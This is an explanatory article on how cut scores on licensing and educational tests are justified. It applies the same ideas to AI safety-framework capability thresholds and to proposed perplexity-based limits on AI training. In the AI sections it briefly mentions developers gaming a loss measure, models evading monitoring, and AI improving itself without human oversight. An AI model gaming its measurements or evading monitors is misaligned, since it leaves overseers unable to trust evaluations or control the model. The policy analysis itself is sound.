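# Validity evidence for cut scores and AI capability triggers

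## Cut scores, performance standards and AI capability triggers

A cut score is the lowest score that counts as passing a test or reaching a higher category. Many tests have one cut score. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, a long-running American survey of what schoolchildren know, has three, for its basic, proficient and advanced levels. Testing specialists use the term validity evidence for the grounds for drawing a particular conclusion from a score. A cut score needs its own validity evidence, because a test can measure well even if its cut score is set too high or too low. Since 2023, developers of advanced AI models have set similar thresholds for capability. When a model reaches one, the company is obliged to add safeguards, report or stop.

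A small change in a cut score can change the result for many people. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body mass index at which an adult counts as overweight from 28 to 25, or from about 170 pounds to 155 for someone five feet six inches tall. This put twenty-nine million more Americans in the overweight category, although neither their weight nor the way of measuring it had changed. Michael Kane, then director of research at the National Conference of Bar Examiners, opened an article in The Bar Examiner (2002) with this case because licensing exams behave the same way. For a given distribution of scores, the cut score alone determines the pass rate, and moving it by a few points changes the outcome for many candidates if it falls in the crowded middle of the distribution.

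### The idea and the number

Kane distinguishes between the performance standard and the cut score, which people often confuse. The performance standard describes the competence that candidates must have, and the cut score is the number meant to separate those who have it from those who do not. Cizek's teaching module *Setting Passing Scores* quotes Kane's 1994 description of the performance standard as the "conceptual version" of the desired competence and the cut score as the "operational version".

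Kane uses lifeguards as an example. Most people would accept that a lifeguard must be able to swim out some distance and swim back with an unconscious person. This performance standard is easy to defend because rescuing people is the main reason for having lifeguards. But it doesn't specify how far or how fast the lifeguard must swim, or how heavy the person should be, so two pool managers who accept the standard could still disagree about whether the test should be fifty metres or a hundred.

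Kane thinks vagueness about the number is a lesser problem than vagueness about what "good enough" means. If everyone is clear about what a lifeguard is for, some imprecision about the required swimming distance is tolerable. Without a shared idea of "good enough", there is no basis for choosing even an approximate number. Kane's example is high school graduation tests. A future engineer needs trigonometry and perhaps calculus, while plenty of adults get by on arithmetic, so no external requirement determines how much mathematics a graduate should know. At the other extreme, when a warehouse job regularly involves lifting fifty-pound boxes, the standard follows from the work. The practice of law falls somewhere in between. It has real requirements and real risks to clients, but it involves so many different activities that it is hard to write a single definition of "competent".

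### How a panel arrives at a number

Standard setting is the procedure that turns a performance standard into a cut score. *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, by Zieky and Perie, describes the usual steps. Policymakers first decide what the cut score is for and which categories to report. Subject experts write the performance standard for each category. Then a panel of qualified people (Zieky and Perie suggest ten to fifteen) meets for about two days to work out the cut score.

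The panel only recommends a cut score. A licensing board, education agency or other body with legal authority then adopts, changes or rejects it. That body may have good reasons for a change that are unrelated to the panel's competence. For instance, it may lower the score slightly because it thinks that, in marginal cases, passing a student is better than failing one.

The best-known way for a panel to set a cut score is the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971 and credited to Ledyard Tucker. Panelists picture a candidate who is only just qualified. In the version in Angoff's main text, they decide for each test item whether this candidate would answer correctly. The version that became popular comes from a footnote, where Angoff suggested estimating the probability of a correct answer instead. Panelists who find probabilities awkward can imagine a hundred barely qualified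 candidates and estimate how many would get the item right.

Suppose three panelists rate a test of four short-answer questions. (With multiple-choice questions the ratings would ordinarily go no lower than the chance of a lucky guess.)

| Item | Panelist A | Panelist B | Panelist C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
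| 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Sum | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The averages in the last column are Kane's, from an endnote in The Bar Examiner; the individual ratings are illustrative. Item 2 is hard, and the panel expects about three in ten barely qualified candidates to get it right. The sum of a panelist's column is the score that panelist expects from a barely qualified candidate. The three totals average 2.0, which is also the sum of the four item averages, so the recommended cut score is two correct answers. Panelist A's total of 2.4 would have required three correct answers, because candidates can only score whole numbers.

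Real exercises use longer tests and usually more than one round, so that panelists can compare ratings and reconsider their own. In Cizek's illustration, thirteen panelists rate ten items twice. Their individual averages range from 57 to 82 percent in the first round and from 63 to 79 percent in the second. The final average is 73.8 percent, so passing requires eight correct answers out of ten.

Under this method, a candidate who exactly matches the one the panel imagined has only about an even chance of passing a test of ordinary length. This is because the cut score is that candidate's typical result, and on any given day the candidate may score a little higher or lower. Zieky and Perie work this out for a related method, and it also holds here.

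### Why the line is a choice

Early specialists tended to treat standard setting as estimation, in which a right answer existed and the panel's job was to find it. That view lost ground from the late 1970s. Gene Glass, an educational researcher, argued in 1978 that all such standards were arbitrary. His opponents conceded that standards rest on judgement, but denied that judgement has to be capricious. Most of the field now holds a view close to theirs. Zieky and Perie write that even a perfectly chosen and trained panel using a perfect method would not find a "true" cut score, because none exists. Kane and Kane (2018) treat cut scores as policies that people set rather than discover, and would judge a cut score by whether it serves its purpose with acceptable drawbacks.

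Competence comes in degrees, so a candidate one point above the cut score is hardly different from a candidate one point below it. Kane and Kane compare cut scores to the income limit for American food assistance, which was $1,307 a month when they wrote. Someone with an income of $1,308 is just as short of food, but a programme for millions of people needs a limit somewhere.

Evidence can still narrow the choice of a cut score, and Kane and Kane use an analogy from medicine to show how far. If a drug does nothing below a dose of about 30 units and has its full effect just above that, the data support prescribing a little over 30, although the choice between 31 and 35 still depends on side effects and cost. If another drug's effect climbs steadily from a dose of zero to a dose of 60, the data rule out very little, and the decision is mostly a matter of judgement. Kane and Kane think high-stakes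 exams usually resemble the second drug. If they are right, evidence can show whether a cut score lies in a sensible region or well outside it, but nobody should expect it to identify the exact point.

Any cut score will pass some candidates who lack the required competence and fail some who have it. A more reliable test reduces both errors. Raising the cut score reduces wrongful passes but increases wrongful failures, and lowering it does the opposite. On a bar exam, a cut score that is too low exposes clients to bad lawyers, while one that is too high keeps capable people out of the profession and makes legal help scarcer and more expensive.

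Whoever sets the cut score therefore has to decide whether it is worse to pass someone who is unqualified or to fail someone who is qualified. This is easy for airline pilots, since a wrongful pass may kill people, but much harder for a school test. Zieky and Perie regard the disagreement as one about values, which data cannot settle. They add that a cut score is needed only if passing unqualified people does harm, since otherwise the best policy would be to pass everyone.

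### Capability triggers

A capability trigger is a stated level of AI capability at which a model's developer must add safeguards, report or stop. Developers state their triggers, usually called "capability thresholds", in published policies known as safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model needs safeguards before release if it reaches High, and while still in development if it reaches Critical.

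A model can reach the Critical trigger for cybersecurity, for example, in either of two ways. It can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

This trigger resembles a performance standard. It describes in words what a model must be able to do, but doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how strong a defence has to be, just as the lifeguard standard doesn't specify the distance. Someone has to decide which test results will show that a model has reached the trigger. The result is the operational cutoff, which corresponds to the cut score. For example, the cutoff might be breaking into six of ten simulated company networks. OpenAI calls such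 a rule an "indicative threshold", meaning a level of performance on an automated test, chosen in advance, which suggests that the model may have reached the trigger.

The division of labour also resembles that in licensing. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Unlike the members of a licensing board, who do not take the exam they oversee, all of these people belong to the company whose model is being tested.

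Cut scores and capability triggers also differ in how they are applied, which affects what evidence one could ask for. Once a bar exam's cut score is set, applying it takes no judgement. An indicative threshold is only one input to OpenAI's decision. The company also relies on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the advisory group can ask for deeper study before it reaches a conclusion. OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that, given test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It named no test or score. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model did meet the trigger, the first to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)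 accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra two days later. An outsider can follow this sequence of decisions but cannot see where the operational cutoff was, or whether there was a single one.

The triggers may also change. Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The September announcements still rated Astra under the Preparedness Framework.

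A developer can also have a trigger without a settled cutoff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified a trigger about AI doubling the rate of AI progress, because the old text could also have meant doubling the productivity of researchers (Anthropic, 2026). This is the kind of vagueness that Kane considers more serious. A tester who does not know which meaning is intended cannot begin to choose a cutoff.

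Capability tests are open to the same two kinds of error as licensing exams, but the consequences are reversed. A high score on a licensing exam earns a permission, so a cut score that is too low endangers the public. A high score on a capability test brings obligations, so the danger comes from a cutoff that is too high, which lets a capable model through without the safeguards it needs. A cutoff that is too low delays the developer and imposes unnecessary precautions. OpenAI wants its tests to have both "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses, but for any given test, moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error and increases the other. OpenAI also treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways of drawing out its abilities, and this is an argument for setting the cutoff on the low side.

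According to Kane, justifying an exam's cut score requires showing that the score reflects the performance standard and that the standard is reasonable given the decision based on it. Testing specialists look for support in how the panel did its work, whether another panel would have reached a similar number, and evidence from outside the standard-setting exercise. For Astra, the same two requirements would mean showing that the test results demonstrate an ability to attack "many" well-defended systems without human help, and that this level of capability, rather than a lower one, is the right place to start requiring safeguards during development.

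## Why a valid test does not make a valid passing score

Evidence that a test measures a skill does not show that its passing score marks enough of that skill, though people often treat it as if it did. Most of the evidence test makers publish supports only the first claim. They compare the questions with the work the test is meant to cover. They check reliability, meaning how similar candidates' results would be if they took the test again. They also correlate scores with other measures, such as grades or supervisors' ratings. None of these checks depends on where the passing score is set, so a bar exam could do well on all of them with a passing score of 200, 266 or 350 out of 400.

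Good content coverage shows that the questions are about the right things, but not how many of them a new lawyer must answer correctly. A reliable test misclassifies fewer candidates wherever the cut score is set, so reliability doesn't justify one cut score over another. Kane treats the step from a score to a decision as an inference that needs its own support. American courts have sometimes accepted a test while rejecting its cutoff.

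### One measure, two definitions of overweight

The body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Lowering the overweight cutoff from 28 to 25 in 1998 did not change the index, its reliability, or how well it predicted heart disease and diabetes.

Evidence linking higher weight to illness prompted the change. Such evidence can help place the line if it shows how risk rises from one weight to the next, but a finding only that heavier people are ill more often is equally consistent with a line at 25, 28 or 31. Even a detailed risk curve does not settle how much extra risk justifies telling people that they have a medical condition. Some experts feared at the time that the lower line would make many people give up trying to lose weight. That objection is to the number 25, and it would stand even if the index measured body fat perfectly. The familiar complaint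 that the index counts muscle as fat is about the measure, and moving the line would not fix that problem.

### One exam, several passing scores

Most American states have used the Uniform Bar Examination in recent years. In 2025 the passing score was 260 in Minnesota and Missouri, 266 in New York and 270 in Texas. Candidates in all four states answered the same questions and could transfer their scores between states. Someone who scored 263 in New York failed there but met Missouri's requirement. States also set their own passing scores on many Praxis tests for teachers.

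These differences prove that the exam does not determine its own passing score, because the evidence about the exam's quality is the same in all four states. But the differences don't mean that any state chose badly. A state short of lawyers may reasonably accept more wrongful passes than a state with plenty. The differences are harder to defend if every state says its score marks the minimum competence for legal practice, unless a new lawyer's work is less demanding in Missouri than in Texas. Identical scores would not have proved much either, since states might have copied one another.

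A ten-point difference in passing scores on a 400-point scale can change the result for many candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that scores follow a bell curve with an average of 275 and a standard deviation of 30. About one candidate in eight would then score between 260 and 270, passing in Missouri but failing in Texas.

### A correlation fits any cut score

Suppose an employer finds that scores on a hiring test correlate at 0.5 with later job performance, which is a strong result for such a test. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 applicants at five cut scores, assuming that scores and performance both follow bell curves and that a "good" worker performs above the applicants' average.

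| Applicants who pass | Good workers who pass | Poor workers who pass | Good workers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 484 | 416 | 16 |
| 700 | 422 | 278 | 78 |
| 500 | 333 | 167 | 167 |
| 300 | 222 | 78 | 278 |
| 100 | 84 | 16 | 416 |

The correlation is 0.5 in every row because it describes how scores and performance move together across the whole group, regardless of the cut score. The test is also useful at every cut score, since good workers always make up more than half of those who pass.

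The employer can use the table to choose a cut score by deciding how bad each error is. If hiring a poor worker and rejecting a good one are equally bad, passing 500 applicants is best because it gives the fewest total errors. If hiring a poor worker is three times as bad, the employer should pass only applicants with at least a three-in-four chance of being good, who at this correlation are about the top 12 percent. The test data supply each applicant's chance of being good, but not the three-to-one ratio or the decision to count above-average work as good enough.

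### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI limits

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed whether AI developers should agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. Suppose the model reads a text of N pieces and gives probability pᵢ to the piece that actually comes next at each point. Then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

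Lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that was always certain and always right would score 0. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options, while a score of 0.80 corresponds to about 2.2 options. Developers also call this figure pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then rewards the model for tasks such as solving problems and writing working code.

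On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a shared measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a lot of data, so progress in prediction is the progress to watch. OpenAI also published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on text held back from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

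OpenAI had much less to say about where a limit should go. Pachocki wants developers to commit to common limits and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki doesn't say in his essay where the first limit should be. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and said that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They gave no number either. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, took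 this to mean that there are no limits at all.

That criticism seems a little harsh, because "People can still monitor it" is at least the beginning of a performance standard, and it ties the limit to something other than the scale. So OpenAI did not claim that a good measure supplies its own limit. But its essay contains figures that a reader could easily mistake for a limit. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

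The evidence for treating 0.70 as a danger line is thin. It comes from one company's models, whose scores were matched to their abilities after the fact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. A "transformative" capability is also not necessarily a dangerous one. Proving theorems and breaking into computer networks may call for different precautions, even if both become possible at the same perplexity.

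Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but found three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. Testing specialists likewise hold that a measure can be good for one use and poor for another.

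The first drawback is that loss does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's figures, which use a combined capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, respectively. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

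The second drawback is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit on pretraining would push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

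The first two drawbacks concern the measure and the third concerns the effects of limiting it, but none concerns where the limit should be. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are probably better things to measure, since Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But even if everyone adopted the combined capability score, somebody would still have to decide whether developers should stop at 150, 160 or 200, and they could not work that out from o3's score of 149.

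Larsen and colleagues do say where the limit should be. They analyse a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no model with lower perplexity than today's for at least a few months. Their reasons are that alignment, security and society's preparations are all inadequate now. These reasons are open to dispute, but they are the right kind because they concern where the limit should be and would apply equally to a limit on another scale.

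### What a benchmark score licenses

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the testing profession's ideas about validity to machine learning. They write M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M supports an inference I only together with some assumptions A. The most modest inference is that a model will do about as well on new examples of the same kind. This inference is justified if the test data are independent of the model (so the developer can't have trained on them), are independent random samples from one fixed population, and are numerous enough.

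Even this first step is a little uncertain for OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-back text. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

To conclude from a model's log-perplexity of 0.70 that developers should stop, we need three more assumptions. How well a model predicts OpenAI's code must track its general ability. Ability at that level must be enough to cause some particular harm, given the safeguards in place. And the expected harm must outweigh the downsides of stopping. More held-back text, or a cleaner sample, would only strengthen the inference about how well the model predicts. The last assumption is a value judgment that depends on how people weigh safety against delay.

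### How far a good scale narrows the choice

A defender of perplexity limits could reply that this exaggerates the difficulty of choosing one. On a well-built scale, different levels correspond to known abilities, so most limits are obviously wrong. Nobody would propose a passing score of 390 on the bar exam. Similarly, a limit at 0.91 would rule out anything that predicts text better than GPT-4, a model from 2023, and a limit at 0.50 would take effect only after the jump that OpenAI expects. Anyone who wants to stop between the mathematical breakthroughs and the next jump has to choose a limit between about 0.76 and 0.70.

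This is a good reply, and it is the reason to prefer a well-built scale. But we narrow the range by knowing what models could do at each level and deciding which jump to avoid. The scale keeps these observations in order, which perplexity does imperfectly, as with GPT-4.5 and o3.

The spacing between scores may also be unreliable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are, since a small difference in score may reflect a large difference in ability or almost none. If so, results at 0.80 and 0.76 are little help in predicting what will happen at 0.72.

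The meaning of a given perplexity also changes over time. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in pretraining, although the later model came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether this carries over to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, steadily more capable models would pass a limit that was sensible when developers adopted it. Bar examiners avoid this problem by adjusting scores statistically, so that a score of 266 stands for the same performance on an easy exam as on a hard one.

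Even on a scale without these faults, the remaining range can represent a long period of progress. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the rate of improvement Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, and nearly three years at the earlier rate. To choose a point within that range, developers would need to know how quickly their ability to monitor models is improving and how much delay they would accept for a larger safety margin.

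## Kane's argument for a cut score and the professional Standards

Because a good test can still have a poor passing score, Kane proposes writing out every step from a candidate's answers to the decision about that candidate, then asking what supports each step. Kane calls the result an interpretation/use argument. It usually starts with the claim that the scorers marked the answers correctly, followed by the claims that the candidate would get about the same score on another version of the test and that people with higher scores are better at the real work. The argument for a test without a cut score can end there. A cut score adds an inference from the score to a category, such as "ready to practise", and the decision depends on that category. Content reviews, reliability studies and correlations support only the steps before this inference.

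### Two assumptions

In 1994 Kane named two assumptions behind inferring a person's category from their score. The first is that the cut score corresponds to the performance standard, so that people who reach the cut score generally have the competence the standard describes and people who fall short generally do not. The second is that the performance standard suits the purpose of the decision.

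Either assumption can fail while the other holds. The warehouse job regularly involves lifting fifty-pound boxes. If the employer tests applicants with a thirty-pound box, the standard is sound but the cut score is too low, and a heavier box would fix the test. If a library required the same strength of its desk clerks and tested them with a fifty-pound box, the cut score would match the standard, but the library would need to drop the requirement because it has nothing to do with the job.

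Police and fire departments used to make a mistake similar to the library's by setting minimum heights and weights that were only loosely related to the work. Kane's article in The Bar Examiner contrasts these rules with a 1990 estimate that firefighting requires an aerobic capacity of 33.5 milliliters of oxygen per minute per kilogram of body weight. Kane considers a requirement of about that level well founded because it is based on the work itself. But aerobic capacity declines with age, so a department may want recruits to exceed the minimum by a good margin, and the estimate does not determine how large that margin should be.

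Both assumptions can also fail at the same time, and the two failures can hide each other. If a standard describes an expert but the cut score is low enough for beginners to pass, the pass rate may look normal.

### Three kinds of evidence

Kane sorts the evidence for a cut score into procedural, internal and external.

Procedural evidence shows that suitable people set the cut score by a suitable method and recorded what they did. It bears mainly on whether the cut score corresponds to the performance standard, since a panel that never discussed the standard is very unlikely to have translated it into a number. It can also bear on whether the standard suits the decision. Cizek, Bunch and Koons (2004), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Setting Performance Standards*, describe how the opening talk to a panel can affect the cut score. If a senior official tells panelists that the aim is to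 raise schoolchildren to world-class levels, they will probably set a high standard. That standard may suit school reform, but it would be a poor basis for certifying minimum competence.

How much a good procedure proves depends partly on how one defines standard setting. Cizek and colleagues quote an earlier definition by Cizek, drawing on the legal idea of due process, in which standard setting is "the proper following of a prescribed, rational system of rules or procedures" that produces a number. By that definition, a panel that follows good rules has done most of what anyone can ask. Kane's definition includes a claim about the people who pass, which may be false even if the panel followed its procedure perfectly. A record of the procedure may be enough to show a failed candidate that the process was fair, but a patient needs more evidence to know whether the nurse is competent.

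Internal evidence comes from the standard-setting data, such as how far panelists agree, whether each panelist's ratings are consistent, and whether another panel would arrive at a similar number. If two panels work from the same standard and recommend 62 and 78, at least one has misread it, but two panels that both recommend 70 may still share a mistake. Agreement also doesn't show whether the standard suits the decision. Kane observes that much of the statistical sophistication in standard setting serves to reduce variation between panels, a kind of imprecision that Kane considers less serious than an unclear standard.

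External evidence comes from outside the standard-setting exercise. It may be the result of a different standard-setting method, which helps test whether the cut score corresponds to the standard, or a criterion such as later performance at work, which can count against either assumption. If nurses who barely passed are harming patients, the cut score may be too low for the standard, or the standard itself may be too low. To find out which, someone has to check whether those nurses meet the standard.

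Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, warns against judging a test by an inaccurate measure of performance. She adds that some tests should not be expected to correlate with performance among the people who pass. Once drivers know the rules well enough to pass a written test, for example, knowing them better may not make them any safer. A lack of correlation above the cut score is therefore not evidence that the cut score is wrong.

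### Looking for weaknesses

Kane follows the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who wrote in 1980 that the job of validation is "to find out what might be wrong" with an interpretation. Favourable evidence is often easy to collect and compatible with several explanations. Shepard retells an example from the psychologist Robert Guion, in which arm length predicted how fast people packed goods on an assembly line. Arm length mattered only because the testers had seated everyone at an arbitrary distance from the materials. Someone looking for support would have accepted the correlation without moving the chairs to see whether it held.

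Another reason to look for weaknesses is that the decision depends on every step of the argument, so more studies of reliability cannot justify it if the performance standard is wrong. The people who run a testing programme also have an interest in defending its cut score and, if left to themselves, may keep adding evidence where the argument is already strong.

Most specialists now accept that there is no true cut score to find, which may make it unclear how a critic could refute one. In later work, from 2013 and 2017, Kane addresses this by asking whether the resulting decisions are reasonable, broadly acceptable and more beneficial than harmful, rather than whether the panel got the line right. A critic can still show that they are not, for instance by finding that almost nobody just above the cut score can do the job. Kane considers criterion evidence especially important when the stakes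 are high, because people are then most likely to dispute the standard.

The "broadly acceptable" requirement is the weakest part of this test. Patients rarely know where a nursing board has set its cut score, and members of a profession may be happy with a high one that limits competition. Some testing specialists also deny that benefits and harms are relevant to validity, a dispute covered in a later section.

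### A nursing test from start to finish

Suppose a licensing board gives newly trained nurses a test of 100 questions and sets the cut score at 70. The performance standard is that a new nurse can give medicines safely and notice when a patient is getting worse, without direct supervision. A candidate scores 72 and gets a licence. The board's argument for that decision consists of six claims, each of which could be false.

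| What the board claims | What would break the claim |
|---|---|
| The 72 answers that earned a mark are correct. | The answer key follows dosage guidance that hospitals have abandoned. |
| The candidate would score about 72 on another version of the test. | Candidates who take two versions in the same week often differ by ten points or more. |
| Candidates with higher scores do better on the ward. | High scorers make as many mistakes as low scorers in a simulated ward. |
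| A score of 70 corresponds to the performance standard. | Most candidates who score just above 70 do not meet the standard when assessors watch them work. |
| The performance standard is the right one for a licence. | New nurses' serious errors come from something the standard leaves out. |
| Licensing people at this level, and refusing those below it, does more good than harm. | Wards close because the board has refused licences to nurses who could have worked there safely. |

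To test the fourth claim, the board might have assessors who don't know the scores watch 120 candidates in a simulated ward. They might find that only 8 of the 40 candidates who scored between 70 and 74 meet the standard, compared with 20 of the 40 who scored between 80 and 84 and 32 of the 40 who scored between 90 and 94. These results would support the test, because higher scorers are better at the work, but they would undermine the cut score of 70. If a wrongful pass and a wrongful failure are equally bad, the cut score should be where about half the candidates meet the standard, which is in the low eighties. If wrongful passes are worse, it should be higher. Neither a complete record of the panel's meeting nor a second panel that also chose 70 would justify that cut score, although the board might fairly ask whether the assessors had watched each candidate for long enough.

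Suppose instead that nearly everyone who passes meets the standard, but hospitals trace most of new nurses' serious errors to handovers between shifts, which the standard doesn't mention. The cut score would still correspond to the standard, but the standard would be inadequate. Raising the cut score to 80 would only demand more of the skills these nurses already have. The board would have to rewrite the standard, add questions about handovers and then set a new cut score.

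Adding all the answers into one total also creates a problem for the board. If 20 of the 100 questions are about doses, a candidate could get all 20 wrong, answer 72 of the other 80 correctly, and pass. The board would then certify that the candidate can give medicines safely, even though they may be unable to work out a dose. Cizek and colleagues think such contradictions are almost inevitable when a detailed description of competence is paired with a single total score. A vaguer description would avoid the contradiction, but employers would learn less from it about what a licensed nurse can do. The board could instead require a minimum score on the dose questions, but that would be a second cut score and would need its own justification.

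### How much evidence is enough

This scheme has no rule for when the board may stop. There is always another group of nurses to observe or another panel to convene, and writers on validity routinely describe validation as a process that never ends. Shepard argues that this advice perversely gives practitioners "permission to stop with incomplete and unevaluated data". They can't be blamed for stopping early if finishing is impossible. Shepard found that test manuals tended to mention a little of each kind of evidence without weighing any of it.

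Shepard's example is the use of school readiness tests to decide which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. Justifying that use requires evidence that low-scoring children do better if they wait. Schools widely used the tests without such evidence, and the comparative studies that existed found no academic benefit from the extra year and some emotional harm. People did not treat those studies as evidence about the validity of the tests.

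Shepard wanted a simpler way to separate the questions that a test's defenders must answer from academic refinements, and drew on the argument-based approach Kane published in 1992. Kane's reply to the objection is similar. The written argument limits the task, because only the claims in it need support. Ambitious claims need more support than modest ones. An assumption that everyone finds plausible can stand until someone gives a reason to doubt it, so most of the effort should go to the doubtful steps. The nursing board needs a study to show that 70 is the right score, but not to show that nurses should give medicines safely.

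This reply is convincing about which questions to ask, but less convincing about how much evidence is needed to answer them. The board can't work out from it whether watching 40 nurses in each score range is enough or whether it needs 400. The board also writes its own argument, so it can make the task easier by leaving out an awkward assumption. Kane expects the argument to be complete, but an outsider may have to notice what is missing. The board could sensibly stop collecting evidence when no further finding is likely to move the cut score enough to matter, but judging that still requires some idea of what the next study might find.

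### What the Standards require

Three American bodies have jointly published the testing profession's rules on these matters since 1966: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association (APA) and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The rules are not law, though court cases and policy documents often cite them. The current edition is *Standards for educational and psychological testing* (AERA, APA and NCME, 2014). Its chapter on cut scores is in the part on operations, separate from the chapter on validity. Four of its standards bear most directly on Kane's argument.

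Under Standard 5.21, whoever sets a cut score must document their reasons and procedure. People outside the programme need this record to look for weaknesses the way Cronbach recommended.

Standard 5.22 requires the procedure to ask for judgements that panelists can reasonably make from their knowledge and experience. An experienced ward nurse can probably tell whether a new colleague gives medicines safely, but may have little idea how many barely qualified nurses out of a hundred would answer a given test question correctly. Kane makes a related complaint about the Angoff method in The Bar Examiner, that the candidate panelists imagine is an abstraction and that answering a test question is not a sample of practice. He would rather have panelists judge the work of real candidates.

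Under Standard 5.23, external evidence of how test scores relate to a relevant criterion should inform the cut score where feasible. Feasibility matters a great deal in licensing because people who fail cannot legally practise, so a board never sees how they would have done.

Under Standard 11.16, the passing level on a test for a licence or other credential must depend on the knowledge and skills that the occupation requires, and a board must not adjust it to control how many people pass. This supports Kane's second assumption, since a cut score chosen to fill a quota serves a purpose other than protecting the public.

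The rule against controlling numbers is hard to reconcile with treating a cut score as a policy that should do more good than harm. Kane lists the availability and cost of professional services among the things policymakers must weigh. Suppose the nursing board lowers its cut score from 70 to 67. It breaks the rule if it chose 67 to produce the 2,000 nurses that hospitals have asked for, but not if it has concluded that wrongly refusing a competent nurse is worse than it had thought, which is the kind of value judgement every cut score involves. The cut score and the resulting licences are the same in both cases, and a shortage of nurses may well have prompted both decisions. Only an honest record of the board's reasons, of the kind Standard 5.21 requires, could show whether it broke the rule.

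None of these four standards directly calls for internal evidence. The commentary in the previous (1999) edition did call for a panel large and representative enough that results "would not vary greatly if the process were replicated". The 2014 edition leaves the general question of how much evidence is enough to professional judgement, which may depend on the stakes.

All four requirements were already in the 1999 edition, as Standards 4.19, 4.21, 4.20 and 14.17, which Cizek and colleagues reprint. The numbers changed when the chapter on cut scores moved from fourth to fifth and the one on credentials from fourteenth to eleventh. The number of standards fell from 264 to 240. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the credentials chapter also became clearer about which standards apply to licensing and which to employment. The distinction matters for Standard 11.16 because an employer with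 ten vacancies can reasonably hire the ten best applicants, but a licensing board has no fixed number of places to fill.

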